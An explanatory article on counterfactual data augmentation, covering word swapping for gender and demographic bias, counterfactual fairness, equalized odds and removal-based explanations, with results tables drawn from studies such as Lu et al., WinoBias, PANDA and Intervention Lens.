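# Counterfactual data augmentation for fairer and more explainable classifiers

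## What counterfactual data augmentation is and what it is meant to do

Counterfactual data augmentation is a way of preparing training data for a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as film reviews, loan applications or photographs into categories. A person or another program copies examples from the training data, changes or removes one feature in each copy (a pronoun, an opinion word, a patch of an image), and leaves the rest alone as far as possible. The altered copies, called counterfactual examples, are added to the originals. Researchers hope that a classifier trained on both will base its output only on the features that ought to matter. Lu, Wu and colleagues introduced the name in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018). They swapped gendered words in training text, so that "The doctor ran because he is late" was paired with a copy that used "she". Researchers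 also use altered inputs outside training, to test a finished classifier for bias and to explain its decisions.

### Why classifiers pick up spurious features

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Training adjusts its internal weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels. This procedure does not take into account why a feature goes with a label. If most training reviews that contain the word "horror" are negative, a weight that pushes "horror" towards "negative" lowers the loss, so training will tend to produce one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such rules shortcuts, which do well on standard benchmarks but fail in more demanding conditions, such as the real world.

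In film reviews, "horror" and "dull" both predict a negative label, so ordinary statistics cannot show why only the link with "horror" seems spurious. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, use a definition from the study of causation, in which a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. Genre fits this definition because changing a film's genre does not by itself turn a complaint into praise. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, are much stricter, and hold that in language understanding every link between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" can appear in a negation or a sarcastic aside, so a competent reader would not decide on that word alone. Many words are spurious under one standard but not the other, so whoever designs the edits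 has to choose between them.

Collecting more data does not help if it comes from the same source, as Gardner and colleagues show with a simple model. Suppose reviews containing the word "horror" are half positive and half negative, but whoever assembles the data throws out each positive one with probability $r$ and draws again. The share of negative reviews among those collected is then $1/(2-r)$. With $r = 0.75$ it is 80%, and collecting more reviews leaves that share unchanged while making the link between "horror" and the negative label easier to detect.

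### Edits that change the label and edits that keep it

In an invented example, 50 reviews contain the word "horror", 40 of them negative and 10 positive. An editor copies each review and makes a label-changing edit, which is a small change, such as replacing "dull" with "gripping", that reverses the correct label. The editor leaves "horror" in place. The 40 negative reviews yield 40 positive copies, and the 10 positive reviews yield 10 negative ones. The combined data then have 50 negative and 50 positive reviews containing "horror", so the word no longer predicts the label. "Dull" is still associated with negative reviews, and "gripping" now appears in more positive ones. Training on the combined data therefore teaches the classifier to rely on what the editor changed and weakens its reliance on what the editor left alone.

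The labels balance only if the editor leaves the word "horror" in place. If it disappeared from half of the 40 reviews that turned positive, the reviews containing it would total 50 negative and 30 positive, so 62.5% would still be negative. The copies alone are 40 positive and 10 negative, so they balance the data only when combined with the originals. If the copies must be free of such links between words and labels on their own, Gardner and colleagues recommend that the edits to each feature flip the label about half the time. They derive this from independence assumptions that, they concede, human edits to real text cannot realistically meet.

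In a label-preserving edit, the designer changes a feature that should not affect the answer and gives the edited copy the original label. Suppose a classifier has to find abusive comments, and its training data mention two religions as follows.

| Comments containing | Abusive | Harmless | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Muslim", originals | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| "Christian", originals | 5 | 35 | 12.5% |
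| "Muslim", after adding swapped copies | 35 | 45 | 43.75% |
| "Christian", after adding swapped copies | 35 | 45 | 43.75% |

Each comment now has a copy with the other word and the same label, so which of the two words appears doesn't help predict the label, and training doesn't push the classifier to treat them differently. Lu and colleagues write the augmented data set as $D \cup \{(c(x), y)\}$, where $D$ is the original set of inputs $x$ with labels $y$, and $c$ is the edit. If an edit changes the label, the copy gets a new label $y'$ instead.

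After swapping, the classifier can still learn to associate both religions with abuse. If only 10% of the comments that mention neither religion are abusive, a mention of either one still predicts abuse. Copying the label also assumes that the swap doesn't change the correct label. If the swap turns a true sentence into a false one, or a harmless joke into an insult, the classifier is trained on a wrong label.

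The literature uses the same name for both practices. *CoBA* (2025), which extends the idea to several kinds of bias at once, describes earlier counterfactual augmentation as minimal changes that flip the label. That description would exclude Lu and colleagues' swaps.

### Counterfactual fairness

Swapping a word is easy. Nobody can take a data record and change the person's race or gender along with everything that would have followed from it, and yet that is what the best-known causal definition of fairness is about. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count a decision as fair to a person if it would have come out the same had that person belonged to another group. To make this exact they need a causal model $(U, V, F)$:

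- $V$ holds the observed variables, which are the sensitive attribute $A$ and the remaining features $X$.
- $U$ holds background factors that nobody observes and that nothing in $V$ causes.
- $F$ is a set of equations, one for each observed variable, that compute its value from its causes.

A predictor $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with features $x$ and attribute $a$,

$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid x, a]$$

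for every output $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute can take. The subscript on $\hat{Y}$ is the value forced on the attribute, whatever its own equation would give, and the $x, a$ after the bar stand for the person's actual record. Working out the right-hand side takes three steps: infer the background factors from the person's actual record, set the attribute to its new value, and recompute everything that depends on it.

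A simple edit falls short at the third step. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers ($U$) have more accidents and also prefer red cars ($X$). Members of one group ($A = 1$) also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. With invented numbers, suppose $X = A + U$ and the accident risk equals $U$. A driver with $A = 1$ and $U = 2$ then has $X = 3$, but would have had $X = 2$ in the other group.

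| Predictor | Actual record ($A=1$, $X=3$) | Only $A$ changed ($A=0$, $X=3$) | $A$ changed, $X$ recomputed ($A=0$, $X=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5X$, which ignores the group | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| $X - A$, which uses it | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Changing only the group column gives the wrong result for both predictors. Any predictor that ignores the group passes this test, including the one here, which charges this driver more for belonging to the group. The test fails the predictor that uses the group to cancel the group's effect on car colour, even though that predictor is counterfactually fair.

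A similar effect appears in real data. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 American law students. A model without the race and sex columns still gave different predictions when they simulated a different race, because the simulated change also altered test scores and earlier grades. Their two fair models had somewhat larger errors (0.918 and 0.929, against 0.873 for a model that used every column).

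The same problem arises in credit. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant whose gender affects their job opportunities, so a counterpart of the other gender would probably have a different financial record. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, point to zip codes, which correlate with race in the United States because of segregation. Changing a person's race but not their zip code may produce a profile that is very rare in the population. The model's output is unreliable on such out-of-distribution inputs.

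Recomputing the other features requires a causal model, which is the approach's weak point. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not in general show which set is right. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which counterfactual world to compare with ours and how to judge whether it is close.

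In practice, researchers use approximations. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test that recomputes the features from an assumed causal model and counts how many predictions switch. Popoola and Sheppard match each applicant with a real one from the other group who has similar finances and the same outcome, without using a causal model. They do not claim that the match is a true counterfactual. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) compare records in which only the protected attribute is flipped with records in which a language model also changes whatever it classifies as dependent on that attribute. They note that true counterfactual outcomes are unobservable, so either version only approximates the causal effect.

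Changing a word can still be the right edit for a narrower question. Kusner and colleagues mention experiments that randomize the names on job applications, and read them as interventions on one aspect of race, namely how others perceive it. Changing the name directly tests whether a reader reacts to it, but doesn't test whether the schools and jobs listed on the application also carry the effects of race.

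### Equalized odds

Group fairness needs no altered inputs. It compares statistics across real people, and the version that matters most here is equalized odds, from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. With $Y$ as the true outcome and $\hat{Y}$ as the prediction, it requires

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y\} \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

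To meet the requirement, a lender must approve people who would repay at the same rate in both groups (equal true positive rates). It must also approve people who would default at the same rate in both groups (equal false positive rates). Here is an invented example of a lender that does both.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 100 | 40 |
| Approved among them | 80 | 32 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
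| Would default | 50 | 60 |
| Approved among them | 10 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Approved overall | 90 of 150 (60%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |

The overall approval rates differ, and equalized odds permits this because the repayment rates differ. It does not address whether past unfairness produced those repayment rates. Hardt and colleagues call their measure oblivious because it depends only on group, outcome and prediction. They prove that situations with different causal structures can produce the same statistics, so no oblivious test can distinguish them.

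Equalized odds therefore compares different people, while counterfactual fairness compares one person with an altered version of themselves. Researchers have since used faces and medical scans to study how far meeting one standard helps with the other. Meeting both doesn't guarantee a useful classifier, because a lender that rejects everybody meets both.

### Explaining a prediction by removing features

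A feature importance explanation scores each word, pixel or column for its contribution to one prediction. A common way to compute the score is to delete the feature and measure how much the output changes. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative. Deleting "dull" lowers the probability to 0.50, so "dull" scores 0.40. Deleting "horror" lowers it to 0.80, so "horror" scores 0.10, which suggests that the classifier has picked up a spurious feature. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 existing methods that use this idea, which they describe as counterfactual reasoning by subtraction. They say three choices define each method: how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results.

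These choices can greatly change the answer. Suppose a review contains both "dull" and "boring", and the probability of "negative" is 0.90 with both words, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.40 with neither. Deleting one word at a time gives each a score of 0.02, as if neither mattered. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. It gives each word a score of 0.25.

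The best way to remove a feature is also unsettled. A method can blank out a word, replace it with a neutral value, or average over plausible substitutes. A text with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is odd. The score would then be a poor measure of what the model relied on in the intact text. Faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, is therefore separate from how convincing the explanation looks, and researchers have devised several measures of it.

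### Training, testing and explaining

Altered inputs have three uses. Developers can train a model on them to change its behavior. They can also test a fixed model by comparing its outputs on matched pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in one chosen feature. Lu and colleagues measure bias this way, as the average difference in score across such pairs. Finally, altered inputs can help explain a single prediction.

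Testing can show that a classifier does not use a pattern, even when that pattern is strongly associated with a label in the training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study found ten surface patterns associated with a label in the training data, used a language model to edit each pattern out while keeping the correct label, and measured how the classifiers' outputs changed. BERT, a text model from 2018, relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later variant, relied on six. One pattern raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data, but neither model used it.

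Every use of the method raises the question of what good behaviour on altered inputs proves, partly because the test can be circular. Lu and colleagues remark that when the same swap defines both the bias measure and the extra training data, one would expect the training to remove the measured bias completely. A good score then shows that the model learned the swap, but the model may still react to gender when the text signals it in some other way.

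The edits are also imperfect. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of their edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. They warn that an edit cannot remove one pattern and leave every other property of the text unchanged. Their measurements therefore capture the effect of the whole edit, which may be larger than the effect of the pattern alone.

A model can also make the same decision about two people for different reasons. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants from different groups with nearly the same finances. The model approves one mainly because of credit score and income, and the other mainly because of employment history and collateral. A test that compares only the decisions would not detect a problem.

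## Swapping gendered and demographic words in training text

Lu and colleagues first tried counterfactual data augmentation on coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The doctor ran because he is late", for example, a program should group "the doctor" with "he". The neural networks they studied score how likely each pair of expressions is to belong together, then use the scores to form groups. Changing "he" to "she" should not change the score, because the doctor's gender has no bearing on who was late. But the scores differed in line with stereotypes. Bankers and engineers scored higher with "he", and nurses and therapists scored higher with "she".

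### The bias score and the swap

Lu and colleagues wrote 20 template sentences, filled them with some sixty occupations, and paired each "he" sentence with a "she" version. For an occupation $o$, let $D_o$ be its matched pairs $(a, b)$ and let $s$ be the model's score. The bias for that occupation, and the aggregate bias over all occupations, are

$$B(o) = \mathbb{E}_{(a,b) \in D_o}\left[s(a) - s(b)\right], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}_o\,|B(o)|.$$

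The absolute value stops opposite biases from cancelling out. If a model favoured "he" by 2 points for doctors and "she" by 2 points for nurses (invented numbers), the plain average would be 0, but the aggregate bias would be 2.

To build the extra training data they used a more careful version of the swap:

1. A program looks up each word in a hand-made dictionary of gendered pairs, such as he–she, actor–actress and king–queen, and replaces it with its partner.
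2. "Her" has two partners. Part-of-speech tags show whether it is an object ("saw her", which becomes "saw him") or a possessive ("her teacher", which becomes "his teacher").
3. The program leaves a gendered word alone if it refers to someone with a proper name. Otherwise "Queen Elizabeth" would become "King Elizabeth". The coreference labels in the training data show which words these are.
4. The copy keeps the original's correct grouping and joins the original in the training data.

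They compared this with an older remedy, embedding debiasing. Word embeddings are the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so "programmer" can be closer to "man" than to "woman". Embedding debiasing finds the direction that separates words like "he" and "she" and removes it from the embeddings of gender-neutral words.

The third model they tested was a language model, which predicts the next word of a text. Its bias score is the difference between an occupation's log probability after "He is a" and its log probability after "She is a", so the score is on a different scale from those of the other two models.

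| Model | Training | Performance | Aggregate bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coreference model | Ordinary | F1 67.20 | 3.00 |
| | Debiased embeddings | F1 67.10 | 2.03 |
| | Augmentation | F1 67.40 | 1.03 |
| | Both | F1 67.10 | 0.51 |
| Second coreference model | Ordinary | F1 69.10 | 2.95 |
| | Augmentation | F1 69.02 | 0.93 |
| | Both | F1 68.5 | 0.72 |
| Language model | Ordinary | Perplexity 83.39 | 0.054 |
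| | Augmentation, careful swap | Perplexity 84.03 | 0.029 |
| | Augmentation, plain swap | Perplexity 83.63 | 0.008 |

F1 combines precision and recall, and higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. Augmentation cut the bias of both coreference models by about two thirds with almost no loss in performance. But the second model updates its embeddings as it trains, and when Lu and colleagues used augmentation and then debiased those embeddings again after training, F1 fell by about three points and the bias reversed to favour women.

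During training on the original data, bias grew as the loss fell in both tasks, because the models learned the stereotypes in the data as they learned the data better. Augmentation kept this growth small. With the plain swap, the language model's bias rose at first and then dropped to almost zero.

In the language model, training on the plain swap removed 85% of the measured bias, while training on the careful swap removed only 46%. This may be partly because the careful swap changes fewer words. But the bias test also uses the plain swap, which ignores proper names, and its template sentences contain no names anyway. As Lu and colleagues had expected, the training edit closest to the test edit reduced the measured bias most.

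### A test with separately written sentences

Zhao, Wang and colleagues published a less circular test in the same year. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), they arrived at gender swapping independently and evaluated it on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences they wrote for the purpose. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation and then uses a pronoun for one of them. An invented example is "The carpenter thanked the secretary because she had found the invoice". The pronoun must refer to the secretary, whether it is "she" or "he". A system is biased by this test if it does better when the pronoun matches the occupation's stereotype than when it does not.

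Their neural system was the same as Lu and colleagues' first model. They replaced names with placeholders, so that "John went to his house" could safely become "E1 went to her house", and used debiased embeddings.

| Sentences | Training | F1, pronoun fits stereotype | F1, pronoun goes against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the meaning settles the answer | Ordinary | 74.9 | 47.7 | 27.2 |
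| | All three changes | 62.4 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
| Grammar settles it too | Ordinary | 88.6 | 77.3 | 11.3 |
| | All three changes | 78.4 | 78.0 | 0.4 |

Augmentation accounts for only part of the reduction. On a separate development set of the harder kind of sentence, placeholders alone reduced the gap from 26.6 to 21.3. Adding augmentation reduced it to 5.9, and also adding debiased embeddings reduced it to 1.1.

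On the harder sentences, the gap closed because the system lost about as much on stereotypical cases as it gained on the others. On the easier ones, it closed mostly because the system lost ten points on stereotypical cases, while its score on the others barely rose, from 77.3 to 78.0. The retrained system had stopped using gender as a clue, as intended, but it got almost no better at the easier sentences it used to get wrong for that reason. F1 on the ordinary benchmark fell only from 67.2 to 66.5.

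Zhao and colleagues also swapped the genders in the ordinary benchmark text. For a neural system that did badly on WinoBias, F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. Real documents usually contain enough other clues that the system's reliance on gender seldom changed the answer. The sentences chosen can therefore affect whether a swap reveals a bias. Zhao and colleagues add in a footnote that their test can show that a system is biased but cannot rule out bias.

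### Names and grammatical gender

Lu and colleagues' exception for proper names keeps sentences sensible, but Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *It's All in the Name* that it can reinforce gender associations. Suppose a text calls Tom a powerful executive and then refers to him as "he". The swap leaves "he" unchanged because it refers to Tom, so the augmented data contain the same sentence twice, which strengthens the link between "he" and "executive".

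To fix this, they also swapped first names. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired names that were similarly common and similarly associated with one gender. If the program instead turned "Taylor", which both men and women use, into "John", many men called Taylor would simply become men called John. If it turned the very common "James" into the rare "Sybil", then "Sybil" would appear mostly in sentences about men and become a new marker of male contexts.

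They also replaced duplication with substitution, swapping each document with probability one half and discarding the original if it was swapped. Duplicated text has unnatural statistics because almost every word occurs an even number of times, and substitution also keeps the data the same size.

The experiments used word embeddings trained on news text and on Wikipedia. One test measures how much closer mathematical words are to male words, and artistic words to female words, than the reverse.

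| Swap used before training | News text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Word list only | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| Word list, with the exception for names | 1.16 | 1.52 |
| Word list and first names | −0.49 | 1.06 |

On the news text, the exception for names removed most of the benefit of swapping. On Wikipedia, swapping the listed words helped little with or without the exception, and only swapping names made a sizeable difference.

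Hall Maudslay and colleagues also looked for indirect bias between words that are not themselves gendered. For example, "football" and "business" may be close only because both are close to male words. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations in the original embeddings and checked whether these still formed a male and a female cluster after each method was applied. With name swapping and substitution, a measure of how cleanly the clusters separate fell by 58% on the news text and 39% on Wikipedia, and it fell much less with every method that lacked name swapping. A classifier could still recover the original gender association of 88.9% of such words on Wikipedia. The researchers do not think all associations between such words should be removed, since "engineer" and "car" may be related for reasons unconnected with gender.

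Word lists also have problems that better pairing cannot fix. Lu and colleagues' dictionary pairs "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a male word although it has long been neutral. "Breastfeed" has no counterpart. Pairing male and female words also excludes people who are neither men nor women.

In many languages, changing one word is not enough to produce a grammatical sentence. The Spanish for "the German engineer is very skilled" is "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" if the engineer is a man and "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta" if she is a woman. Four words change, and which ones have to change depends on the language. In Hebrew, verbs agree with gender too. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a system that works out the rest of the sentence from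 one changed noun. It first parses the sentence into a tree $T$ that links each word to the word it depends on, and gives each word a part of speech and a tag $m_i$ for features such as gender and number. Then it changes the gender tag of the chosen noun, finds the most probable tags for the other words, and finally writes out the word forms that fit. The third step uses the model

$$P(m_1, \dots, m_n) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i(m_i) \prod_{(i,j) \in T} \psi_{ij}(m_i, m_j),$$

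where $n$ is the number of words and the second product runs over the linked pairs in the tree. The factor $\psi_{ij}$ is high when the tags of two linked words agree as the language requires for their parts of speech and grammatical relation, and training sets its values. The factor $\phi_i$ favours each word's existing tag, so that the system changes no more than agreement demands.

Native speakers edited sentences by hand for comparison. The system produced the right form for about 90% of the other words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, but it missed roughly a quarter of the necessary gender changes in Spanish and well over a third in Hebrew. It handles phrases such as "an engineer and a writer" poorly because it cannot determine whether the two nouns describe one person.

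Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on Wikipedia text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, with and without the copies. They measured stereotyping by comparing the probability of phrases such as "the good engineer" in the masculine and the feminine. Stereotyping fell by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. The test phrases use the same list of nouns as the edits, so this result raises the same doubt as Lu and colleagues' scores. The effect on grammar is easier to interpret. After training on plain swaps, the Spanish model gave the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct "el ingeniero bueno". After training on the full rewrites, it gave the correct phrase a clearly higher probability.

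Editing English training text may not reduce bias in other languages. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which fine-tuning (further training) a multilingual version of BERT on English data increased its bias in French and German.

### A model trained to rewrite text

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, paid people to rewrite passages and trained a model on the results instead of adding more rules. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers produced 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages, a collection called PANDA. About 70% of the rewrites change gender, and the rest are split almost evenly between race or ethnicity and age. The model takes a passage, one word in it and a target, such as "man" or "Asian", and changes the word and everything that depends on it to match the target.

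The rewriter replaces "her" with "his" or "him" as the grammar requires, without using a rule. Given "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek", it produced "He bent over to kiss his friends cheek". One rule-based tool produced "him friends cheek", and another left the sentence unchanged.

To rewrite a whole data set, a program goes through it one passage at a time:

1. It finds every word in the passage that refers to a demographic group.
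2. For each word it lists the possible targets. For "lady", these are "man" and "non-binary or unspecified".
3. It picks one combination of word and target at random, each with the same probability.
4. It puts the rewritten passage in the new data set in place of the original.

As in Hall Maudslay and colleagues' substitution, the amount of data stays constant. Groups that are rare in the source become more common, because every passage about a frequent group is rewritten to be about a different group.

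Qian and colleagues pretrained a model, FairBERTa, from scratch on a rewritten version of RoBERTa's training data. They also fine-tuned both FairBERTa and RoBERTa on rewritten versions of the data for specific tasks. The next table compares the pretrained models on three bias benchmarks, for a small and a large training corpus. Lower scores are better on HolisticBias and the association tests. Each CrowS-Pairs item contains two sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability. The ideal score is 50.

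| Benchmark | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, HolisticBias | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Race, HolisticBias | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| Age, HolisticBias | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Age, CrowS-Pairs | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
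| Word and sentence association tests | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

For gender, every measure improved at both corpus sizes. For age, HolisticBias improved and CrowS-Pairs got much worse with the small corpus, while the reverse happened with the large corpus. For race with the large corpus, HolisticBias improved slightly while CrowS-Pairs got worse. Qian and colleagues suspect that errors in CrowS-Pairs are partly to blame, and that ages are hard to rewrite because texts express them in so many ways. Using only one of these benchmarks could have led to a firm and possibly wrong conclusion about age. Accuracy did not suffer. With the large corpus, FairBERTa averaged 84.65 on six language tasks and RoBERTa averaged 84.29.

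For classifiers, Qian and colleagues proposed the fairscore, the share of predictions that change when the rewriter alters the input:

$$F_S(f, X) = \frac{|\{x \in X : f(x) \neq f(\tilde{x})\}|}{|X|}.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $X$ is a set of test inputs that mention people's demographics, and $\tilde{x}$ is the rewritten version of $x$. Fine-tuning the large RoBERTa on rewritten data lowered its average fairscore from 4.66% to 3.23%, and FairBERTa's from 3.57% to 3.19%. Some individual scores rose, however. RoBERTa's went from 4.03% to 6.45% on a small data set that tests entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). The same rewriter also supplied both the training data and the test data, so a lower fairscore partly shows that the classifier has adapted to this rewriter's output.

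The rewriting can make text factually wrong. In one passage, Queen Victoria becomes King Victor, who never existed. Such errors do little harm when the task is to judge the tone of a review, but Qian and colleagues advise against using the method to detect misinformation, where it matters who did what. Their method also weakens every association with a demographic group, harmful or not, because they saw no objective way to separate the harmful ones from the rest.

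They worried about how others might use the names "FairBERTa" and "fairscore". Their paper warns against "fairwashing", in which a developer passes a simple but incomplete test and then declares a model safe. They stress that a low fairscore does not guarantee that a model is fair.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

The bias scores so far mostly compare sentences or word associations, and they don't make clear whom a bad score would hurt. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) argue that researchers should measure bias in a real task whenever they can, because improvements in a model's internal associations may not carry over to its decisions. Researchers can do this with Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. If a classifier recognises 90% of the male surgeons but only 75% of the female ones, its true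 positive rates differ by 15 percentage points, and an employer who uses it to find candidates would miss a larger share of the women.

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, made counterfactual biographies for this task without choosing any words to swap. They used a network to turn each biography into a vector, a single list of numbers that represents the whole text, then changed the vector and used another model to turn it back into text. That model generates a draft, compares the draft's vector with the changed one and revises the draft, up to 20 times. They hoped the vector would contain traces of gender that no word list covers.

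They tried three changes to the vector:

- LEACE erases gender, so that no simple (log-linear) classifier can recover it from the vectors.
- MiMiC shifts the vectors of one gender so that their mean and covariance match those of the other.
- MiMiC+ does the same and then pushes each vector further along the line between the two means.

They summarised the gender gap over the $K = 28$ professions as

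$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\text{TPR}_{k,\text{women}} - \text{TPR}_{k,\text{men}}\right)^2},$$

where TPR is the true positive rate, so a few large gaps count for more than many small ones.

| Training text | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.42 | 14.27 |
| Biographies without gendered words | 85.33 | 11.22 |
| Originals plus LEACE copies | 86.59 | 12.95 |
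| Originals plus MiMiC copies | 86.12 | 12.13 |
| Originals plus MiMiC+ copies | 85.76 | 10.59 |

All three kinds of copy narrowed the gap, and none lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points. But deleting the gendered words, which is far less work, narrowed the gap more than two of the three did. Only MiMiC+ did better, though modestly, and it still left about three quarters of the original gap.

The copies also show what the vectors associate with gender. One original describes Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer. In the MiMiC+ version, "Ms. Barry" practises family law and handles child custody, none of which was in the source. Biographies of male doctors often lost the title "Dr." and gained "Ms", and the word "developer" became more common in texts changed from female to male. These are poor edits of a single feature because they bring in stereotypes along with the new gender. They may still be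 useful as training data, perhaps because of those stereotypes. A classifier trained on an attorney's biography that mentions "child custody" may be less likely to treat stereotypically feminine content as evidence against the attorney label. Avitan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their chosen measure, the gap in true positive rates, is fairly robust to the makeup of the test set. Orgad and Belinkov tested one classifier on the same collection with three test sets, the original and two with equal numbers of men and women in every profession. The total gap in true positive rates hardly changed (2.35, 2.41 and 2.38 on their scale). The gap in precision, the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct, was less stable. In the original test set, it favoured women more in professions where more of the training examples were women, with a correlation of 0.71,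 but in the balanced sets the correlation was −0.80 and −0.89. Measured by precision, the same model therefore appears to have opposite biases depending on who is in the test set.

### Choosing which copies to add

All these studies edit as much of the data as they can. In 2023, Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues, in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, found that using fewer copies can give fairer results. They worked with three collections of online comments that people had labelled as sexist or toxic. One contains 16,907 tweets but only about 1,600 gendered pronouns, so many of its copies are exact duplicates. They briefly trained a classifier and then scored each comment by how much swapping its gendered words and names changed the output:

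$$\text{GE}(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(c(x)) \rVert_2,$$

where $f$ gives the model's raw outputs and $c(x)$ is the swapped comment. "Oh my god.... When will this show end" contains no gendered words and scores 0. "Okay king of the Wikipedia Nazis" scores 0.36, so its copy with "queen" has more to teach. (Researchers working on toxicity classifiers have also penalised such differences directly during training.)

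The method keeps a random 30 to 50% of the original comments and adds up to half of the copies, starting with those that score highest. This gave better fairness scores than adding every copy or substituting half of the originals, on all three collections and with both BERT and RoBERTa. It used at most half as many examples as full augmentation, and a standard measure of classification performance fell by no more than 3%. Fairness was worst when Zayed and colleagues kept the lowest-scoring copies instead.

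They conclude that some examples in augmented data are useless and that others do harm by reinforcing stereotypes. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because their method also drops at least half of the originals, which changes the balance between originals and copies. They also report the best of 18 mixes for each way of ranking examples, but only one version each of full augmentation and substitution, which gives their method an advantage. Their results include equalized odds and demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions). Their version of demographic parity is another test on swapped text, because it compares artificial sentences with the same sentences after the gendered words are swapped, rather than comparing groups of people.

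### Tests on newer language models

Two recent papers apply the method to models that generate text, mainly as a baseline to beat. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, fine-tuned the openly available models Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. Unusually, they trained on anti-stereotyped sentences from StereoSet instead of swapping words in ordinary text. StereoSet, like CrowS-Pairs, is a benchmark that measures how often a model rates the stereotyped version of a sentence as more likely. The researchers then tested the models on other StereoSet sentences and on CrowS-Pairs. The ideal score on both is 50, meaning the model favors the stereotyped version half the time.

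| Model | StereoSet, gender | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69.83 | 62.98 | 69.52 |
| Mistral-7B, augmented | 51.98 | 58.78 | 71.43 |
| Llama3-8B | 75.29 | 60.31 | 74.29 |
| Llama3-8B, augmented | 69.05 | 40.08 | 51.43 |

Mistral's gender bias nearly disappeared on StereoSet, which supplied the training sentences, but on CrowS-Pairs it fell by only about four points, and religious bias rose slightly. Llama3-8B improved little on StereoSet, while its CrowS-Pairs score went from about ten points above the ideal to about ten points below, meaning it now favored the anti-stereotyped sentences. Liu and colleagues' own method swaps the two sets of training sentences when it detects such a reversal, and it brought Llama3-8B's CrowS-Pairs score to 49.62.

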